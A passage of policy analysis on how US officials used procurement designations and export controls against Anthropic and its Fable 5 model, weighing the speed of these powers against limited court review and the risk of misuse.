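Officials can use procurement and export law much faster than courts can review their decisions. Hegseth issued a formal designation seven days after his ultimatum. Lin provisionally blocked the designation 23 days later but took almost six months to reach a final ruling. Anthropic shut down its two models on the day it received the export directive.

Export controls are also harder to challenge. Lin struck down the designation partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from that review, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution.

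These powers let the administration compel AI developers as well as rely on its voluntary approach to AI safety. Trump's June order ruled out compulsory approval of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department stopped foreign nationals from using Fable 5. When the department lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

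Speed is useful if a model is dangerous. Commerce could stop foreign access to Fable 5 without waiting for an accident. California's officials have no power to do this under SB 53. But neither procurement nor export law requires officials to show that their action makes AI safer. The Pentagon used its power against a developer that wanted to keep humans in control of lethal force, and a future administration could use export controls to punish a critic.

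Both powers also work best on companies like Anthropic, which sell to the government and its contractors and keep their models on servers they or their partners control. Commerce could not have withdrawn an open-weight model in the same way.
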